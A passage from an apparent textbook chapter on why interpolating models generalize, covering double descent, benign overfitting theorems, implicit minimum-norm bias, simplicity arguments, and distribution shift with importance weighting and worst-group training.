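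Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that the horizontal axis in double descent plots combines two ways of adding parameters. In Belkin and colleagues' experiment with decision trees, a single tree first gains leaves until it can grow no further, and then more trees are added and averaged. For any fixed number of trees, test error follows a U or falls steadily as leaves are added, and adding trees only lowers it. The second descent begins where the experimenters switch from adding leaves to adding trees. Curth and colleagues could move the peak, or remove it, by switching earlier.

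Least squares changes similarly at p = n. Up to that point, the data determine a coefficient for each new feature. Beyond it, the data determine the coefficient vector along only n directions, and adding features changes which directions those are.

To put all these models on one axis, Curth and colleagues use the fact that each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. With weights s_i(x) for an input x, the *effective number of parameters* on a set of m inputs is

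$$\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x_j)^2.$$

A method that averages the k nearest examples has n/k effective parameters. An interpolating model has n effective parameters on training inputs, since each prediction copies one outcome, but it can have far fewer on new inputs. In the Gaussian example with 100 training examples, the model with 1,000 coefficients has about 11 on new inputs. Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the number of effective parameters on new inputs for trees, boosting (which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and linear regression, and the double descent curves became U-shaped.

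Part of this result follows from the definition of the effective number of parameters. For fixed weights, noise adds variance to the predictions equal to σ²/n times that number, so risk tends to rise as the number increases. Computing it requires a trained model, whereas a parameter count is available before training. Still, the measure shows that a larger model can depend less on individual noisy outcomes.

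Curth and colleagues left deep networks out of their study. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) later extended the measure to neural networks by adding up linear approximations of the training steps. In networks with one hidden layer, trained to distinguish cats from dogs, the effective number of parameters on training images kept rising with width, while the number on test images fell past the threshold. The calculation needs gradients for every training and test example at every step, which probably makes it impractical for very large networks.

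*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also argues that double descent is not peculiar to deep learning, and reports that PAC-Bayes bounds on population risk can follow the double descent curve. These bounds can be lower for models that compress well, and past the interpolation threshold larger models can be more compressible at a similar training risk.

### Many models with the same training risk

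Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that networks with perfect training accuracy can differ widely in test accuracy. The small Inception network and a plain network with three hidden layers both have 1.6 to 1.7 million parameters, and both reached 100% training accuracy on the true CIFAR-10 labels without regularizers. The Inception network reached 85.8% test accuracy and the plain network 52.4%.

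Parameter settings of a single architecture can have the same training risk but different population risks. A linear model with more coefficients than examples usually has infinitely many exact fits. Zhang and colleagues point out that one could choose a fit that also reproduces random labels on the test data. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this as a gap in empirical risk minimization, which does not specify how to choose among fits with equal training risk.

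In some problems, the exact fit that training finds also predicts new examples worse than a model that fits the training data badly. Ranade and Sahai illustrate this with one training example whose label is 1. Its input has one useful coordinate, equal to 10, and a thousand irrelevant ones with magnitudes around 1. A gradient step from zero that fits the example exactly leaves a test error of 0.83, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. The best step for new examples is about ten times as large and reduces the test error to 0.09. The model then predicts 10 for the training example, a squared error of 81. There is a perfect predictor that also fits the example, but gradient descent starting from zero cannot reach it using this example alone.

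These results bear on which risk is the objective of training because they limit what R_S can explain. The gradient of R_S drives the updates and excludes models that fit the sample badly. But with squared-error loss, R_S and its gradient are both zero at every interpolating setting, whether the model predicts new examples well or at chance level, so R_S cannot select among those settings. The selection has to come from the architecture, the starting values and the update rule, which together give the procedure its *inductive bias*, a tendency to produce one model rather than another that fits equally well.

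## Benign overfitting, from 2018

In 2018 Belkin, Hsu and Mitra analysed a rule that fits every noisy outcome and still comes close to the lowest possible population risk when the inputs have many dimensions. When a linear model has more coefficients than training examples, infinitely many settings fit the sample exactly, and gradient descent always ends at a particular one. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when that fit also comes close to the lowest possible population risk. They called this *benign overfitting*, meaning that the training risk is zero on noisy data and the excess risk still goes to zero as the sample grows.

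### Which exact fit gradient descent finds

A linear model can fit a single training example with features 2 and 1 and outcome 5 using the coefficients (2.5, 0), (0, 5), (2, 1), or any other pair on the line through them. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, ends at (2, 1). This is because the gradient is always a multiple of the example's input, so every step moves the coefficients along the direction (2, 1), and only one point in that direction fits the outcome.

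That point is also the exact fit with the smallest *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. Its norm is 2.24, compared with 2.5 and 5 for the other two. To see why this holds in general, put the n training inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the outcomes in a vector y. Every gradient step adds a combination of training inputs, so the coefficients always have the form Xᵀa for some vector a. If no training input is a combination of the others, only one such vector fits the data:

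$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

Any other exact fit equals θ̂ + v, where Xv = 0. Then v is perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to θ̂, so the other fit has a larger squared norm, ‖θ̂‖² + ‖v‖². The training loss doesn't penalize the norm. Training reaches the minimum-norm fit because of the starting point and the form of the updates, and a run that starts elsewhere ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point.

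A similar result holds for classification when a linear classifier can separate the two classes and the loss is logarithmic. The coefficients grow without limit, but Ranade and Sahai note that their direction approaches that of the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. This happens because the loss on a correctly classified example falls roughly exponentially with its score. If two examples have scores of 10 and 20, the loss on the first is about 22,000 times as large, so it supplies nearly all of the gradient. Late in training, only the examples closest to the boundary still noticeably affect the updates, which turn the boundary away from them. The maximum-margin classifier is also a minimum-norm solution, because it has the smallest coefficients that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. *Benign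 Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (Liu and Xia, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that least squares on the labels produces the same classifier in some high-dimensional problems.

### The theorem for linear regression

A small norm does not by itself make a fit good. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the outcome is a linear function of the input plus noise with variance σ². The inputs vary along perpendicular directions with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ ..., the eigenvalues that also determined the order of fitting in early stopping. For the directions after the first k, they define two *effective ranks*:

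$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \cdots}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \cdots}.$$

Both measure how many directions the tail effectively has. If it consists of p directions with equal variance, both equal p.

Now let k be the smallest number for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant above 1 that the theorem leaves unspecified. The noise then adds to the expected excess risk an amount of order

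$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\right).$$

Bartlett and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form, which differ only in their constants. The term k/n is the usual error from estimating k coefficients, σ²/n for each. The other term is the error from fitting the remaining noise with the tail. If no k below a fixed fraction of n qualifies, the excess risk is at least a constant multiple of σ², so the overfitting is not benign.

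Suppose there are 1,000 examples and ten strong directions, each with variance 1. The tail has a million weak directions, each with variance 0.00001, for a total variance of 10. Then k/n is 0.01 and n/R_k is 0.001. The model fits the noise in all 1,000 outcomes, but this adds only about 0.011σ² to its risk on new examples, up to constant factors.

If only 2,000 weak directions share the same total variance, n/R_k is 0.5 and the sum is 0.51σ². Since r_k is twice n, the formula applies with k = 10 only if b is at most 2. For a larger b, the theorem gives the constant lower bound, so the conclusion is the same.

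An approximation without unknown constants shows how far to trust these figures. Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, use a standard one. Find the number κ for which

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa} = n, \qquad \text{and let } D = \sum_i \left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2.$$

The noise then adds σ²D/(n − D), which is 0.011σ² for the million weak directions and 1.0σ² for the 2,000. The second value is twice the rough figure.

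### How a model can hide noise

The same example shows how fitting noise in the training outcomes affects new predictions. The weak part of an input has a squared length of about 10, because a million directions contribute 0.00001 each. The weak parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of about 0.01 in size. To fit an error e in one training outcome, the model can add e/10 times the weak part of that example's input to its coefficients. This changes its prediction for that example by e, and its prediction for a new example by about e/1,000. The contributions from 1,000 training examples have random signs, so their sum is typically about 0.03σ. The square of that is 0.001σ², which is the term n/R_k. With 2,000 weak directions the inputs overlap much more, and the same calculation gives 0.5σ².

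Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin described such a fit in 2021 as the sum of a simple part and a spiky part. In the example, the simple part uses the ten strong directions and is the part useful for prediction. The spiky part fits the noise, and its typical size is σ at the training inputs and 0.03σ at new ones. It stays that small only if new inputs vary as little in the weak directions as the training inputs did. If inputs in deployment vary more in those directions, the fitted noise can cause larger prediction errors.

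Fitting noise in many weak directions also acts as a useful, implicit ridge penalty on the strong ones. The minimum-norm fit recovers on average about λ/(λ + κ) of the true coefficient in each direction, the same share as ridge regression with a penalty of κ. With a million weak directions, κ is 0.01, so the model learns 99% of each strong coefficient.

If the weak directions vary too much, that implicit penalty becomes harmful. If each of the million has a variance of 0.01, their total variance is 10,000 and κ rises to 10. The model then learns only 9% of each strong coefficient and fits most of the training outcomes with features that don't help predict new ones. The theorem therefore also requires r_0, the total variance divided by the largest single variance, to be small compared with n. In the benign version of the example r_0 is 20, and in this one it is about 10,000.

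The minimum-norm fit may need far more data than necessary, even where it eventually predicts well. In a larger version of Ranade and Sahai's noise-free example, with 50,000 irrelevant directions, the minimum-norm fit needs 500 training examples to reach a test error of 0.25, while the best combination of the training inputs needs about 15.

Bartlett and colleagues' conditions are in tension, because the tail needs many directions of similar variance but a small total variance. With a fixed, infinite list of variances, only a very narrow range of decay rates meets the conditions. Overfitting is benign when the variances are proportional to 1/(k ln²(k+1)), but variances proportional to 1/k^1.1 already fall too fast. The range is much wider if the number of directions is finite and grows faster than the sample size.

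It is unclear how much of this carries over to neural networks. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models with a huge number of features, but those features depend on one another in ways the theorem excludes. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not apply directly even to these networks.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Many interpolating methods fall between harmless and useless. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by the limit of their expected population risk as the sample size goes to infinity.

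| Class | Regression | Classification | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | lowest possible risk | lowest possible error | ridge-penalized kernel regression, networks stopped early |
| Tempered | higher, but finite | higher, but better than guessing | one nearest neighbour, networks trained to interpolation |
| Catastrophic | infinite | same as guessing | Gaussian kernel without a penalty, least squares with as many coefficients as examples |

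The table includes methods that do not interpolate, because the definitions concern only the population risk.

One nearest neighbour, the rule that classified each mango by its closest match, is the standard tempered method. Suppose two classes are perfectly distinguishable, but 10% of labels are wrong in both the training data and new data. With enough examples, the rule's error is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, while the best possible error is 10%. More data brings the neighbour closer but does not correct its label, so the error stays at 18%. A majority vote of three neighbours would have an error of 12.2%, but it would no longer fit every training label.

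Interpolation can also be benign in a fixed number of dimensions. One interpolating method predicts a weighted average of all the training outcomes, where the weight on each outcome grows without limit as the new input approaches the corresponding training input. The prediction therefore matches the observed outcome at every training input, but elsewhere it depends on many outcomes.

Mallinar and colleagues derive all three classes from a single method, *kernel regression*, which finds a minimum-norm fit in a very large, often infinite, set of features computed from the input. If the i-th largest variance among these features falls as i^(−α), with α above 1, the squared error approaches ασ², so the excess risk is (α − 1)σ². For the Laplace kernel on d-dimensional inputs, α is 1 + 1/d, so the excess risk is 0.5σ² in two dimensions and 0.1σ² in ten. Variances that fall faster than any power,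 like those of the Gaussian kernel, give catastrophic overfitting. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous but closely matched their simulations.

These results are compatible with those of Bartlett and colleagues because the two groups take different limits. The million weak directions were harmless with 1,000 examples. With 500,000 examples, n/R_k would be 0.5, and with close to a million examples the model would reach the double-descent peak. For overfitting to stay benign, the number of weak directions has to grow faster than the sample. Mallinar and colleagues instead keep the problem fixed and add data, which they consider closer to practice.

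They also tested neural networks. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles), networks that interpolated flipped labels still made errors on correctly labelled test images even as the training set grew. Each additional percentage point of flipped labels eventually added roughly a point of test error, as it does for one nearest neighbour. The same happened in a task where the correct label was always 1. On images of the digits 0 and 1, networks came close to zero error despite the flipped labels when training was stopped at the best time.

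In a regression task, the test error came close to its minimum early in training and began to rise when the training error dropped below the noise variance. From then on, the network could lower R_S further only by fitting noise. The datasets were moderately sized, and no theorem shows that interpolating networks must be tempered, but in these experiments early stopping clearly did better than training to interpolation.

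### Other norms, other inputs

The minimum-norm theorem describes plain gradient descent, but developers mostly train large networks with other update rules. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, point out that in some settings Adam favours the exact fit with the smallest ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute coefficient. The ordinary norm is ℓ2, and the sum of the absolute coefficients is ℓ1. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) had already given conditions for benign overfitting under any norm, but its proofs require Gaussian inputs.

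Barzilai and Shamir remove that requirement for every ℓp norm with p above 1, including ℓ∞. They assume the input coordinates are independent and not heavy-tailed. For ℓ2, their conditions match those of Bartlett and colleagues: the number of weak coordinates must be much larger than n, and their total variance much smaller than n. The variance condition is stricter for ℓ∞. If there are N weak coordinates, each with variance s², the theorem requires s²N², rather than s²N, to be much smaller than n. In the example with a million weak directions, s²N is 10 but s²N² is ten million, so with a sample of 1,000, overfitting is benign for gradient descent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is benign under ℓ∞.

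Benign overfitting can disappear for ℓ1. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the excess risk can grow in proportion to σ² log n when every input coordinate is either plus or minus some constant. Earlier positive results for ℓ1 therefore depended on Gaussian inputs and do not extend to all well-behaved inputs.

Imanov and colleagues show that small changes in the covariance of the inputs matter too. In the example, if the variance of 1,000 of the million weak directions rises from 0.00001 to 0.01, each still has only a hundredth of the variance of a strong direction, but by their approximation the excess risk from noise rises from 0.011σ² to 0.18σ². The model now fits much of the noise with these thousand directions, where new inputs overlap far more with the training inputs. They also construct a sequence of such problems in which the relative change in the covariance goes to zero, yet the excess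 risk from noise goes from zero to 0.17σ².

Very large changes can be harmless if they affect few directions. Adding k new directions of any size changes D/n by at most 3k/n, so one direction with a variance of a million would change it by at most 0.003 in a sample of 1,000. The number of directions with variances close to κ matters, because a direction's influence falls off exponentially with the distance between the logarithm of its variance and the logarithm of κ. To know whether a fit is benign, a developer would therefore need to estimate the middle of the spectrum accurately, not just the strongest directions.

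Combining two sets of features can also change whether overfitting is benign. Liu and Xia consider a learner that can use either of two related inputs, such as readings from two sensors, or both together. For regression, they find a condition on effective ranks that the combination satisfies whenever each input does, however the two are correlated. Outside that condition, they construct pairs of inputs for which overfitting is benign on each input alone but causes lasting excess risk on the combination.

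Classification has no such protection. Liu and Xia show that two benign inputs can combine into a harmful one, and two harmful inputs into a benign one. Regression needs coefficients of the right size, but a classifier needs only the right sign, so it can still work when the signal is heavily shrunk, as long as the noise in the prediction is even smaller. Adding an input can change the signal and the noise in opposite directions. In one of their constructions, the same combination makes classification benign and leaves regression harmful.

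### Stored noise and expressed noise

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) gives an account that covers any kind of classifier. Anyone with an interpolating model and the training inputs can recover all the training labels, including the wrong ones. Every such model therefore stores the same amount of label noise, nH(Y|X) bits, where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about a label once the input is known. Methods differ in how much of that noise affects their predictions on new inputs, which Nikolaou measures as *expressed information*. This is the entropy of a method's predictions for a single new input across many training runs, each on a fresh sample. It is zero if the predictions are all the same and one bit if they are split evenly between two labels.

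Nikolaou compared five methods on an artificial task with 4,096 examples. The label depended on one feature with eight values, and sixteen other features were irrelevant. Either 10% or 20% of labels were flipped, depending on the value of the relevant feature. All five methods fit almost every training label and stored about 2,437 bits of noise.

| Method | Expressed information (bits) | Excess risk |
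|---|---|---|
| Lookup table plus majority vote | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

The lookup table returns the stored label for any input it has seen. For other inputs, it takes a majority vote among the training examples that share the relevant feature. New inputs almost never match old ones, so the wrong labels it has stored are almost never returned. Nikolaou built this method as an illustration, and it works only because the relevant feature was specified in advance. The random forest performed nearly as well without that information.

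For two classes, Nikolaou proves an exact formula for the excess risk in terms of the expressed information at each input, whether the method's most frequent prediction there is right, and how predictable the label is. For minimum-norm regression, the corresponding quantity is the variance term of Bartlett and colleagues.

Expressed information is essentially a measure of variance, so its link to excess risk partly restates the bias-variance decomposition. It also does not explain why a given network expresses little of its noise. Developers can still use it to choose among interpolating models without validation labels. They train each candidate on two separate halves of the data and pick the one whose two versions agree most. On 15 real datasets with label noise, the accuracy gap between the chosen model and the best candidate was 60% smaller with this method than with a held-out set. The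 method fails when a candidate's two versions agree on the wrong answer, as those of underfitting models often do.

### Is the preference a preference for simplicity?

Minimum-norm and maximum-margin fits seem to be the simplest available, and several researchers think this is why they predict well. In a 2021 survey, Mikhail Belkin proposed choosing the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly, a principle he called "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that benign overfitting needs only a flexible class of models, a loss that penalizes a poor fit, and a preference for simpler solutions. Wilson measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes the model.

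This view also explains the second descent in double descent. A larger class contains every exact fit in the smaller one and usually some smoother ones, so its smoothest fit is at least as smooth. If smoother fits predict better, larger models should predict better too.

Sterkenburg and colleagues question that "if". They say that in the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of models, and a theorem connects it to a small generalization gap for every P. They know of no comparable theorem for the newer explanations, which concern the simplicity of a single model. They argue that these explanations invoke simplicity in place of a theorem, so that a substantial assumption about the data looks like a familiar rule of method.

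Their objection is especially strong because a model's simplicity depends on how people describe it. In the example with features 2 and 1 and outcome 5, recording the second feature in units a tenth the size changes its value to 10 and the minimum-norm coefficients to 0.096 and 0.481. For a new case where the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the old fit predicts 2 and the new one predicts 0.096. Only the units have changed, and each fit is the "simplest" in its own units. Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem, since a different programming language can make a long description short.

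One type of theorem does apply to single models. Before seeing the data, choose a code in which each model has a description of some number L of bits. A union bound that gives shorter descriptions a larger share of the failure probability δ then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

$$R_P(f) \le R_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a description of 1,000 bits gives a margin of 0.08, and one of 10,000 bits gives 0.26. Researchers have used refined versions of this bound to obtain meaningful guarantees for real networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound holds for any code, even one that gives intuitively simple models long descriptions. It is tight only if models that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem. They also regard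 Wilson's version as essentially structural risk minimization.

The bound has a further weakness when the labels are noisy. By Nikolaou's count, an interpolating model of two-class data with 10% flipped labels has to store 0.469 bits per label. Its description is on average at least that long, so the margin cannot fall below about 0.40, however large the sample. A benign interpolator would have an error of 0.10. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin avoid this problem by applying classical theory only to the simple part of the fit, which has a short description and does not fit the noise. They then use a separate argument to show that the spiky part does little harm.

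That argument exists for linear regression, and so do theorems about low-norm fits. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* gives an upper bound on the population risk of every exact fit whose norm is small enough. In the million-direction example, if the noise and the true coefficients both have size 1, the bound is about 1.21, apart from correction factors that approach 1 in large problems, and the lowest possible risk is 1. But the guarantee depends on the spectrum of the inputs. With 2,000 weak directions instead of a million, gradient descent still favors low-norm fits, but the result is poor.

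Examining the trained model does not always remove the need for that knowledge. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) shows that, within a broad class of error bounds that can depend on the trained model, any bound that holds for a wide enough range of distributions must be too high by a constant for some quite ordinary one. So in linear regression, a small norm goes with a low population risk for some distributions but not for others. This supports Sterkenburg and colleagues against any general principle, but it does not rule out Wilson's more modest claim that the data people actually use favour models with short descriptions.

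Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to justify such a claim. One is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this principle too strong when stated so generally. They add that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but then the world's simplicity cannot also be used to explain that success.

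Alternatively, people may make the data simple when they choose categories, standardize measurements and assemble datasets. This is plausible for curated, labelled images but less convincing for internet text, which developers collect largely as they find it.

The remaining option is to look for assumptions that hold in particular fields. Batterman and Woodward argued in 2025 that natural images have characteristic correlations and power-law statistics that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data. This option gives up on a single principle behind all benign overfitting, but it best fits the linear theory, where the same minimum-norm rule is nearly optimal on one spectrum and poor on another.

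## Deployment data that differ from the training data

The minimum-norm fit predicts well for some input distributions and poorly for others, and the inputs a model receives in deployment may vary differently from its training inputs. A developer's options for addressing the resulting difference between R_Q and R_P depend on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Suppose again that half the mangoes at the first market are brown and half are green, and that 90% of the brown ones and 50% of the green ones are good. The best predictions are 0.9 for brown and 0.5 for green, and their population risk is 0.17.

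*Covariate shift* changes the distribution of the inputs but not the relation between inputs and outcomes. At a market where only 10% of the mangoes are brown, but mangoes of each colour are good as often as before, the risk of these predictions rises to 0.234 because there are more green mangoes, which are harder to predict. The buyer still cannot lower the risk by changing the predictions.

*Label shift* changes how common each outcome is, while good mangoes and bad mangoes each look the way they did before. If a poor harvest lowers the share of good mangoes to 20%, a brown mango is good with probability 0.49 and a green one with probability 0.10, so the old predictions for both are far too high.

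*Concept shift* changes the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose the stalls switch to a variety that is best when green, so that 50% of the brown mangoes and 90% of the green ones are good. Half the mangoes are still brown and 70% are still good, but the old predictions now have a risk of 0.33, which is worse than ignoring colour and always predicting 0.7.

A buyer who looks at the mangoes in a new market without tasting them would notice the first two changes but not the third. Even after noticing a change, the buyer cannot decide from the colours alone whether to change the old predictions. After the poor harvest, 26% of the mangoes are brown, but covariate shift could produce the same percentage, and in that case the buyer should keep the old predictions.

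The three kinds of shift often occur together in real data. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) traces this to hidden variables that influence both the inputs and the outcome. When the distribution of such a variable changes, all three can occur at once. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but a linear model trained on the pooled data predicts that it falls.

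### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the source examples can still provide an estimate of R_Q. Write p(x) and q(x) for the probabilities of an input under P and Q. Since p(y|x) is the same in both places,

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_{x,y} q(x)\,p(y|x)\,\ell(f(x),y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y|x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

The deployment risk is therefore an average over the source distribution with each loss weighted by q(x)/p(x). At the market with few brown mangoes, the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for brown mangoes and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for green ones. A buyer who must choose a single number would predict 0.7 without the weights and 0.54 with them, and 0.54 is the true share of good mangoes at that market. The same weights correct held-out losses, which otherwise estimate R_P. Under label shift, the weights are q(y)/p(y).

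Using the identity requires three things. Every input that can occur in deployment must be possible under the source distribution, because no weight can make up for mangoes that never appear in the sample. The relation between inputs and outcomes must be unchanged. The ratio q(x)/p(x) must also be known, which usually means estimating it from unlabelled inputs. Density estimation is hard when there are many features, so *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) estimates the ratio itself instead of estimating both densities and dividing.

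Even with the right weights, the estimate is noisier. A common rule of thumb calculates the effective sample size by dividing the number of examples by the average squared weight. That average is 1.64 here, so a thousand mangoes give an effective sample size of about 610. The reduction becomes severe with more features. If ten independent features each shift from 50% to 90% in this way, the average squared weight is 1.64 to the tenth power, or 141, and a thousand examples give an effective sample size of about seven. The largest weight, 357, belongs to a type of mango that makes up 35% of the new market but appears about once in a thousand at the old one.

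Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when weighting is worth this drawback. Weighting helps if the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true relation. If the model can represent the true relation, ordinary unweighted training is at least as good in large samples as any weighted version. The mango buyer's two models show the difference. The model with a single number cannot be right for both colours, so the weights determine which colour it fits better. In the model with a separate number for each colour, weighting multiplies all the brown losses by 0.2 and all the green losses by 1.8, which changes neither number.

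### A bound on deployment risk

If nobody knows the weights, there is still an upper bound on R_Q. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the standard one, for two labels and the zero-one loss. For every classifier f in a class F,

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + D + \lambda,$$

where

$$D = \sup_{g,h\in F}\big|\Pr_P(g(x)\neq h(x)) - \Pr_Q(g(x)\neq h(x))\big|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h\in F}\big(R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\big).$$

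The first term is the risk on the source, which can be estimated from held-out data. The second, D, measures how much the rate at which two classifiers in F disagree can differ between source and deployment inputs. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of source inputs and 40% of deployment inputs, D is at least 0.35. Changes in the inputs that never affect whether two classifiers in F agree do not increase D. If F has finite VC dimension, D can be estimated from unlabelled source and deployment inputs alone. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on the two distributions that a single classifier in F can achieve. It is large if no classifier in F does well on both.

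The proof compares f with that best joint classifier, h*:

$$R_Q(f) \le R_Q(h^*) + \Pr_Q(f\neq h^*) \le R_Q(h^*) + \Pr_P(f\neq h^*) + D \le R_Q(h^*) + R_P(h^*) + R_P(f) + D.$$

The classifier f can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, which gives the first inequality. The probability that they disagree is at most D higher under Q than under P. Finally, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

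Suppose 90% of brown mangoes and 10% of green ones are good, and the buyer uses the rule "brown means good", which is wrong 10% of the time. If the share of brown mangoes falls from 50% to 10%, the rule is still wrong 10% of the time, but D is 0.4 and λ is 0.2, so the bound is 0.7. If the new market instead sells a variety that is best when green, with the percentages reversed, the rule is wrong 90% of the time. D is zero because the share of brown mangoes is still 50%. Only λ, which is 1, reflects the change, and nobody can estimate it without labelled mangoes from the new market.

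So the bound is loose when the shift is harmless, and when the shift is harmful, it depends on a number that we cannot estimate from source data. In practice, this makes even a few labelled examples from Q valuable. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a weighted combination of source and deployment losses. Their bound for the best combination is never worse than the bound for using the deployment examples alone.

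### Interpolation cancels the weights

Shimodaira's result already suggests that weighting does little for very flexible models. For a model that can fit every training example exactly, the argument takes one line. Losses are never negative, so for any positive weights

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i = 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \ell_1 = \dots = \ell_n = 0.$$

Every positive weighting therefore has the same minimizers as no weighting. The weights might still affect which minimizer training reaches, though not for linear models with squared loss, where gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm fit whatever the weights.

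With logarithmic loss, the weights lose their effect gradually. The loss on a correctly classified example falls exponentially with its score, so multiplying the loss by 256 has the same effect as lowering the score by ln 256, or about 5.5. That matters a lot when scores are around 5 but very little when they are in the hundreds. In a linear model, the direction of the coefficients approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier whatever the weights are.

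Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary networks behave this way. They trained image networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the networks assigned more images to the class with the larger weight. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the weights had no clear relation to the share of test images classified as dogs. The same happened when 5% of the labels were flipped, so that the classes were no longer perfectly separable in principle but the network could still fit the sample.

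They also compared the finished networks image by image. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weights but different random seeds. Taking majority votes over nine seeds raises the first figure, but the comparison gives no evidence that the weights had a lasting effect.

A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect of weighting the examples, presumably because it keeps the scores from growing. Dropout, which does not limit the size of the parameters, had no such effect. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on the penalty, because the effect of a given set of weights then depends on a setting chosen for other reasons. Removing examples from one class did change the predictions. This is consistent with the algebra, because a removed example has a weight of zero and the model no longer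 has to fit it.

How much this matters depends on the length of training. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases, the influence of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, but people usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained the fading of the weights' influence by gradient descent's preference for large margins. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the weights still matter in a finite run because they affect the margin and the balance between source and target.

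### Training for the worst group

A developer who does not know Q may be able to list some distributions it could be. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training examples into groups and let Q be any mixture of the groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the risks on the groups, so no mixture has a higher risk than the worst group. Their method, *group distributionally robust optimization*, minimizes the average training loss on the group where that loss is highest.

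The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can do well on average by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people are men. The MultiNLI task is to determine whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are much more common in the contradictions.

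The argument about weights applies here too. A network that fits every example has the lowest possible loss on every group, so it minimizes both the worst-group loss and the average loss. The table gives the accuracy on test examples from the worst group.

| Dataset | Regularization | Ordinary training | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
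| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, all the networks fitted at least 99% of the training examples in the worst group, and worst-group training made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. On the third, Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points even without extra regularization, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the failure as general. The gain may have occurred because the logarithmic loss never reaches zero, so the objective still influences the path of training.

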